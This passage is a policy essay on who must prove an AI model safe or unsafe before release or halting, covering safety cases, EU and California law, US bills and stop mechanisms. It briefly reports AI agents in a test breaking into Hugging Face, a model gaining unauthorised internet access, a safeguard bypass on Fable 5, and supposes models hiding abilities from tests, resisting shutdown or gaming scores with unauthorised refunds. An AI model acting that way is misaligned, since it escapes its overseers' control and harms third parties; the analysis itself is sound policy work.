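A very strict limit also implies that a false stop is much less harmful than a disaster. Under the threshold formula, refusing a model because it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster makes sense only if the disaster is about 100,000 times as bad as keeping a sound model off the market. That ratio is plausible if the disaster is a pandemic and the false stop delays a better chatbot by a few months, but less plausible if the same model would speed up the search for vaccines.

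Affirmative safety amounts to a ban if even a careful developer could not meet the standard with the methods available. A regulator could begin with rough estimates and a limit that the most careful companies can meet, then ask for better evidence as the methods improve. It would have to tell the public that the early estimates are rough, or people would take a model's approval as a guarantee.

### Why some people want regulators to show harm first

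People who want the government to carry the burden can point out that most new models do little harm and that nobody can list the benefits of a model that a developer never releases. The same problem made it hard to count the medicines patients lost to stricter drug laws. A long approval process could also delay developers who obey it while a less careful competitor, perhaps in another country, releases first.

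Political abuse is a more serious worry. An official who needs no evidence to remain unconvinced can more easily block a model for reasons unrelated to safety than one who has to explain to a judge what is wrong with it. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the Trump administration treated new models unpredictably and used opaque standards to judge their risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A developer that has to meet an undisclosed standard can't know what evidence to bring.

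These arguments are much weaker when the developer can't withdraw the model, for instance because it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. They also depend on the government being able to get the evidence it needs, which American chemical regulators often couldn't do. A government that has to prove harm therefore needs a right to see the developer's test results or to run its own tests. The developer would then carry the burden of production, and the government would carry the burden of persuasion.

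### What goes into a safety case

A developer that has to justify releasing a model could use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Until then, engineers in industries such as petrochemicals mostly had to follow detailed design rules, which didn't encourage them to ask whether the whole system was safe.

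A safety case starts with a claim. The vendor of the hospital's triage model might claim that septic patients will wait no longer than when nurses triage by hand. The vendor then has to argue for the claim, for instance that the model ranks septic patients at least as high as nurses do, and that nurses catch most of the ones it ranks too low. The evidence might be a test on last year's records and a one-month pilot. The vendor also has to state the scope, such as adults at this hospital and this version of the software, because the argument may fail outside it.

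Then a reviewer looks for gaps. She might ask how many confused patients over 80 were in last year's records. If there were only 12, the test can hardly show that the model ranks such patients correctly. She might also ask whether nurses caught the model's mistakes during busy night shifts or only on the quiet afternoons of the pilot. The vendor can collect more evidence, add a safeguard or narrow the claim, and the decision-maker sees both the objections and the answers. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

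### A published example

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary chatbot with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free account can use it, and a second AI system reports suspected misuse to staff. The claim in the safety case is that the chatbot has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

The developer argues that the chatbot isn't capable enough to cause a disaster, even if it tries. The developer consults experts on which abilities would be dangerous, sets a red line for each, and argues that the model is below every line. The evidence includes test results, a report by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. The argument leaves a margin for a year of better prompts and add-on software, and for some extra training. Once users'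 improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The explicit structure makes the argument easy to attack. A reviewer could ask whether the experts thought of every dangerous ability, whether the model did badly on a test because it recognised the test, and how the developer would notice that users had exceeded the margin. If users exceeded it in two months rather than a year, the safety case would expire while the chatbot was still on sale.

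The number in the claim is harder to defend than anything else in the sketch. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Suppose also that if the tests missed one, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to kill at least 1,000 people. That alone is a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, 500 times the limit. To get below the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its tests, and no existing test of a chatbot justifies that much confidence.

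The limit may also be too strict. An event that kills 1,000 people and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year causes an average of one death every 10,000 years. A model that saved even one life a year would more than make up for that. A limit this low makes sense only if the possible disasters are far larger than 1,000 deaths, or if the people at risk have a claim to protection that benefits to others can't outweigh. Buhl and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and don't claim it would be good enough for a real model.

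A weak safety case often has plenty of evidence but no argument. For example, a developer might report that its chatbot refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests, that outside testers found no critical problems, and that the company followed its own safety policy, then conclude that the chatbot is safe to release. But a user can keep asking, and if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give him a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The developer also hasn't explained whether such an answer would help anybody build a weapon, how long the outside testers had, or why following the policy should keep people safe. Each of these questions might have a good answer, but the reviewer shouldn't have to supply it.

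Critics of safety cases worry that a long, professional document will reassure people even when its argument is bad. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The accountability experiments suggest starting early, because a team that begins its safety case the week before a launch has already committed itself and will probably write a one-sided argument for release. Requiring the team to state its claims and tests before training begins leaves it time to discover that the model isn't safe enough.

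### How companies decide

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Under such a rule, somebody must make the case for giving more people access to a model before they get it.

Reviewing a model before staff use it matters because the model can do harm inside the company that built it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight. AI developers also use new models to build their successors, which drug companies don't do with experimental drugs. Most laws that apply at public release would come too late to cover this internal use.

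OpenAI still decides for itself whether to release its models. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The next day, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The cancelled release shows that the company can hold back a model voluntarily, but the report about the warnings shows why it matters whether a reviewer can block a launch or only advise against it.

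Company rules also differ in how they treat inconclusive tests. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company scored each model's risk and could release it only if the score with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. If a company applies such a rule only when tests clearly show danger, a model with unclear results can be released. Anthropic did the opposite in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against people seeking help with biological and similar weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

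Take 200 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and a test that often gives an unclear answer:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the danger level | 1 | 126 |
| Unclear | 12 | 50 |
| Clearly above the danger level | 7 | 4 |

A company that restricts a model only when the test clearly shows danger will restrict seven dangerous models and four safe ones, and miss 13 dangerous ones. If it instead restricts every model unless the test rules out danger, it will miss only one dangerous model but restrict 54 safe ones. The stricter rule catches 12 more dangerous models and restricts 50 more safe ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about 4.2 times as bad as restricting a safe one.

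The harm from a false stop depends on what the company does next. Anthropic added safeguards and released the model anyway, so a mistake would mainly waste money and cause some questions to be wrongly refused. If the company had to cancel the release instead, the stricter rule would keep 50 more safe models from reaching anyone and would be harder to justify. A company can therefore use a low standard for adding safeguards and a higher one for withholding a model.

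The two rules also give companies different reasons to improve their tests. A company has little reason to pay for a clearer result if an unclear one costs it nothing, but if an unclear result means expensive safeguards, a better test could save money. The company might also choose an easy test that almost any model clearly passes, so someone outside the launch team should pick the test.

### The European presumption

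European law uses a rebuttable presumption to decide which general-purpose models need the closest attention. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chatbot in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues took ten times that many. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless the developer convinces the Commission.

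Below 10^25 operations, the burden is on the Commission, which can still designate a model as posing systemic risk if it shows that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the model's size, how autonomously it works and how many tasks it can learn. The Act also presumes that a model has a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear how the Commission would apply most of the other criteria, so a small developer can't easily predict whether it will have to comply.

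The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, and a huge model could be harmless. But the developer knows the amount before it finishes training, and the regulator will seldom dispute it. A mistake also has fairly mild consequences. Robodebt sent people bills when they couldn't rebut its presumption, but a developer that fails to rebut the European one may still release its model. It has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must therefore produce evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone before release.

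### California's disclosure law

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom acknowledged the risks but vetoed the bill.

A year later he signed SB 53, which protects employee whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, though they may redact trade secrets. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident presents an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly (2025) analysis. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the act creates no new liability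 for harm that a model causes, according to a California State Senate press release.

A developer has to publish a plan and follow it, but nobody has to approve the plan before a release. A developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised, but can probably comply by promising very little and doing that much, although its customers and competitors can read how little it promised. European chemical registration has the same weakness.

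*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, defends this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that could support better rules later, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

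According to Lau and colleagues, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The evaluators could help the state check what developers publish, but SB 53 still gives no one the power to delay a release when the evidence is poor.

### The executive order and the 21-day bill

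The federal government has so far relied on voluntary access. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a framework for companies to offer new models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order, but it may still worry about the government's other powers, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

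Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would require developers of the most advanced models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The bill wouldn't require the agency's approval or force the developer to fix anything. If the agency found a serious flaw on day 20 and the developer disagreed, the developer could release the model the next day.

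Even so, this kind of access would help a government that has to prove harm more than a voluntary framework would, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer. But three weeks may not be enough. If a thorough test for dangerous biological knowledge takes six weeks, the agency would have to make its case with the test half finished.

In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. One blocked proposal would have required 45 days of access before release. The extra 24 days would leave time to finish that six-week test, but would also delay the release of a safe model. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee that reviews the auditors' findings. Trump called the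 commitments morally binding, so a company that broke them would mainly risk its reputation.

### Who would have to persuade the judge

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go beyond access and let the government block a release, but they differ in who has to prove what.

Anthropic has been sending lawmakers a draft bill that would put the burden of persuasion on the government. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them as long as this didn't compromise their independence. If the evaluators found a risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The department would then have to present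 the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

The judge could do so only for a danger of at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. This threshold is much like SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. No other federal department could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

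The draft gives the government evidence it couldn't easily gather itself, which solves part of the information problem. But the department would lose if the evidence were inconclusive. If evaluators reported that they couldn't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the department would have little evidence to give the judge, and the company could release the model. Anthropic itself treated the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 as a reason to add safeguards. A company may reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than the one it wants a court to enforce, especially if it distrusts the enforcers. But a competitor with looser rules would only have to meet the legal standard.

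Senate negotiators have been discussing a draft that comes closer to placing the burden on the developer. It would give companies a duty of care to prevent catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators were still debating how much power the government should have, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

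Whether the government or the company has to go to court affects whether the model is available while the judge decides. Suppose a case takes three months. If the government must win before it can block a release, as in Anthropic's draft, the model may be on the market for those three months unless the judge orders a temporary stop. If the company must challenge a block already in force, as seems to be the intent of the Senate draft, the model stays off the market for three months even if the government was wrong. Under the first arrangement, a developer could publish the model's weights before the ruling, and a block might then come too late because published weights can't be recalled.

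The Senate draft also depends heavily on what "reasonable" means, which the negotiators haven't made public. American courts don't always accept common industry practice as reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By that reasoning, if a $1 million test checks for a danger that might cost billions, an AI developer couldn't justify skipping it by pointing out that its competitors skip it too. A developer that had spent heavily on good tests and found nothing could meet the duty without proving that its model was safe. This makes the standard much easier to satisfy than a limit of 1 in 100,000, but it also allows the release of a dangerous model if careful testing happens to miss the danger.

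The rules and proposals have one thing in common. If the developer does the required paperwork and no official acts, the model goes out:

| Rule or proposal | What the developer has to provide | What the government can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above the compute threshold | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Demand information and corrective measures |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan and risk evaluations | Seek penalties if the developer breaks the act |
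| Executive Order 14409 | Access for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Test and advise |
| Warner's bill | Access for at least 21 days | Test and advise |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic independent evaluations | Ask a judge to block the model |
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Audit the developer or block the model, subject to a court challenge |

None of them would require an official's approval before release, as the 1962 drug law did. The Senate draft comes closest to the 1938 law, which let a drug go on sale unless officials objected. Such a rule works only if officials have the staff and time to object, and AI developers release models far more often than drug companies release drugs.

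None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote on a draft would have to wait until after the November election. Trump had already said existing powers were adequate, which suggests he wouldn't sign new rules. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to start again.

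The next Congress may be more willing to put the burden on developers. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party thinks AI's rapid growth demands action. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Trump could still veto any of these measures, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

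## Halting a system already in use

Once a system is running, the people who want to stop it usually have to make the case. This can happen even in an organisation whose written rules put the burden on those who want to go ahead, as two space shuttle accidents show.

### Having to prove danger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch of Challenger would be much colder than any before it. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints wouldn't seal properly in the cold. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F.

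NASA's procedure required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly, so an unresolved doubt about the boosters was formally a reason to wait. In a conference call the evening before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof moved to the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that NASA asked for more data showing that temperature itself made the problem more serious. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour, then said that the data were inconclusive and that they therefore recommended a launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, which was the opposite of a normal review. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

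Inconclusive data favoured launching Challenger only because the engineers had the burden of persuasion. Launching wrongly would do far more harm than waiting unnecessarily, which favoured a delay. NASA had already postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds, so everyone knew what another day's delay would involve. If losing the crew was even 1,000 times as bad as losing a day, NASA should have waited once the chance of disaster passed 0.1%. NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

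In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers expected the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, looked up the argument that had cleared an earlier mission to fly despite the foam problem. She wrote that the argument "was lousy then and still is", but most of her questions concerned the next launch, because another foam problem could delay it.

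Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. It also found, in a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the flight had been adequate to determine what the foam had done. The engineers bore the burden of production, although their managers could order the pictures far more easily.

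Both investigations began with an accident, so they can't show how often engineers ask for delays that turn out to be unnecessary. But with a threshold of 0.1%, NASA should wait even if the engineers are wrong in 99 cases out of 100. The managers had also grown used to a flaw, which NASA and Thiokol had come to treat as an acceptable risk, according to the Challenger commission.

Regulators faced the same question about the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft already in service. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the plane keep flying, although it estimated that December that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines flight then crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that China grounded the plane on 11 March, Europe on 12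 March and the FAA on 13 March, last of the main regulators. The FAA had said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, but changed its mind after new evidence suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. China and Europe had acted before that evidence was available.

### Stopping without giving a reason

Anyone who sees a rider caught in an escalator may press the red button without asking permission, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than 20 minutes as his shirt tightened around his throat. He died ten days later. The transit authority began reminding passengers about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Perez gives a similar example from aviation, where pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and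 go round again if their approach is unstable, but do so in only about 3% of cases.

A stop that needs no reason is also easier to misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each. Honest mistakes would add to that. Railways have reduced the disruption by changing the alarm so that it applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. But when smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

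Toyota's car factories use a similar compromise. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to look while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation. Suppose workers pull the cord 100 times a day, leaders clear 90 of the problems in time, and five of the ten resulting stops prove unnecessary. If each stop lasts three minutes, the unnecessary ones total 15 minutes a day.

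Some machines are dangerous to stop. California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order, because a sudden halt can itself cause a hazardous release. In Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left it shut down. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An organisation therefore has to know that a system is safe when it is off before letting anyone stop it without giving a reason. A hospital can check this for its triage model by practising a shift with paper forms.

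If that practice shift goes well, the hospital could let any charge nurse switch the model off for 12 hours without giving a reason. Suppose nurses do this ten times a year. Nine of the shutdowns are needless and add 108 hours of triage by hand, while the tenth stops a faulty model that would otherwise have run for another three weeks, or 504 hours, while the nurse collected evidence. The rule is worthwhile if an hour of running the faulty model is more than about a fifth as bad as an hour of needless triage by hand.

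### Missing powers and heavy burdens

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has made the largest study of whether anyone stops harmful AI systems. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently under rules that he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. The other 1,213 divide as follows:

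| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry it out or compel it | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology to stop it | 126 |

The system did not stop in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Most of the 241 stops happened because a company withdrew the system or an agency, court or service provider intervened. Automatic cut-offs accounted for only 32.

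The first figure is more reliable than the others. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in five. The database overrepresents failures because a quick stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Under the rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms counted as a gap in the law, although reliable screening for them doesn't exist either. For systems that act by themselves, such as driverless cars, the gap was in the technology in 30 of 35 cases.

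These figures are stronger evidence of missing authority than of heavy burdens of justification. Perez's categories record whether someone could have stopped a system, but not how much that person would have had to prove or write. A charge nurse who is allowed to switch off the triage model, but delays because of a three-page form, would appear among the 340 unused stops. So would a nurse who never noticed a problem, and one who noticed but didn't care. Even if a heavy burden explained all 340, it would account for only 35% of the incidents in which nobody stopped the system.

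The study could also miss some burdens. The 737 MAX counts as a system that somebody stopped, even though 346 people had died by then. COMPAS, the risk tool that Wisconsin judges may still consider at sentencing, counts as a case of missing authority, but courts did hear challenges to it. An opponent with better evidence might have persuaded a court to halt its use.

Perez looked for powers to stop AI in 40 laws, standards and company policies from around the world. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those, the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use the system.

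### Nineteen days without Fable

American officials had no general law for halting AI in June 2026, so they used export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company had released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but only a small group of organisations defending computer networks got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. The government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

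According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, a much larger halt than the order required. A developer that can cut off one group of users or disable one capability can limit the damage when an order turns out to be mistaken.

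The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass from the government and had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws, that nobody had shown any harm, and that applying the same standard would halt nearly every new model, since all known safeguards have weaknesses of this kind. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

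The evidence was weak if Anthropic described it accurately. Suppose there was a 5% chance that Fable's safeguards had a dangerous gap. If testers can find a minor bypass in 90% of sound safeguards and 99% of dangerous ones, finding one raises the estimate only to about 5.5%. An official who halts the model at that point must have been almost ready to halt it without that finding. But the government never published its directive, so Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and officials may have known more. They could also reasonably have thought that a few days offline would do less damage than attacks that nobody could undo.

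Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

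The government had stopped the model without publishing its reasons, and Anthropic then had to persuade officials to let the model return. Anthropic had no published standard for how much would be enough. It ended up blocking behaviour it regarded as routine defensive work, and its new classifier still burdens users by wrongly flagging more of their ordinary programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, though it didn't describe these promises as conditions of the return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

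### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff and software agents stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face didn't have to prove the agents were dangerous, because a company may shut intruders out of its computers without giving them a reason.

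It is harder for a developer to stop its own work. On 7 August, as Perez recounts, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules require it to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The company treated its doubt as a reason to act, which put the burden on whoever wanted to carry on, but it did not fully halt development. It suspended the internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported a further pause on 18 August, which stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

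OpenAI went further in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, although Lau and colleagues date the start of the training pause to 25 September. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

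The 35-second figure doesn't include the time it takes to get the order. Suppose an engineer sees an agent probing an outside network at two in the morning and needs a director's approval to stop it. If reaching and convincing the director takes 40 minutes, the agent runs for 40 minutes and 35 seconds. Letting the engineer on duty stop any job immediately and explain afterward could save OpenAI more time than a faster switch.

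A company's own rules also let it decide whether it has crossed the limits they set. Executives who want to keep a release on schedule can demand stronger evidence from staff who ask for a pause. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida has tried to move this decision outside the company by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Who may order a halt, and what they must show

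The EU's AI Act gives several people and bodies the power to halt AI systems. Article 14 will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control that lets the person overseeing them bring them to a safe halt. The article does not require her to give a reason. Article 26 will require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to consider that it may present a risk even when used as instructed. This is a low standard, but a hospital may never learn enough about the vendor's model to suspect a risk. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

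Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To demand that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't repeat this condition for a withdrawal, which is a more severe measure, though a court might well ask for comparable evidence anyway.

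In the United States, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to stop its model, or to take another proportionate step, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions or abilities from monitoring, and loss of control. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

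| Rule | Who acts | What justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Nothing specified |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system, which must suspend it | Reason to consider that it may present a risk |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| South Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
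| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The US secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred |

South Korea's law requires whoever receives the request to comply unless there is good cause not to. The American bill puts more of the burden on the official, who couldn't act on a warning that an incident was likely. If the government learned that a model had a 30% chance of causing a fatal accident next week, it would have to wait or use another power. By Anthropic's account, the June order would not have met the bill's standard either.

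Still, the bill doesn't always require damage. It defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could apply to ordinary faults. Read literally, it might cover a customer-service agent that raises its satisfaction scores by handing out unauthorised refunds. The words "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" can also make the definition too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply, and the government could have replied that the attack took place outside the test environment.

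The company would have to obey an order while challenging it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violating the order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The burden of any delay in the appeal would therefore fall on the company. Anthropic's own draft bill on blocking releases would instead require the government to win in court first.

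A court can demand more evidence than an agency expected. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If a government halted every AI agent because one company's agents had broken into a network, other developers could raise the same objection. They might have a good case if their systems were built differently.

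### Starting again

Stopping a system and restarting it are separate decisions, and whoever justified the first need not justify the second. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, but airlines couldn't fly it again until they had made the changes the agency ordered. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the plane stayed grounded for 20 months. The agency set no date for the plane's return and didn't require the accident investigations to finish first. Boeing understood the plane's software better than anyone else, so it made sense for the company to produce most of the evidence that the fix worked.

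None of the 40 instruments that Perez examined specifies who may authorise an AI system's return to service, or on what evidence, so a hospital has to decide both for itself. Suppose it stops its triage model whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. The charge nurse's charts raise the estimate to 8%, and she switches the model off. A week of checks then lowers the estimate to 4%. By the hospital's own rule, the model should go back on. If the director insists on a risk below 1%, the model will stay off at a level of risk that wouldn't have justified stopping it.

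A stricter standard for restarting can be sensible if the halt revealed a fault that the vendor should have found, because missing it casts doubt on the vendor's other tests. But once nurses learn that switching the model off tends to mean losing it for months, they will want to be very sure before they do it, so a rule that lets them stop it without giving a reason would achieve little.

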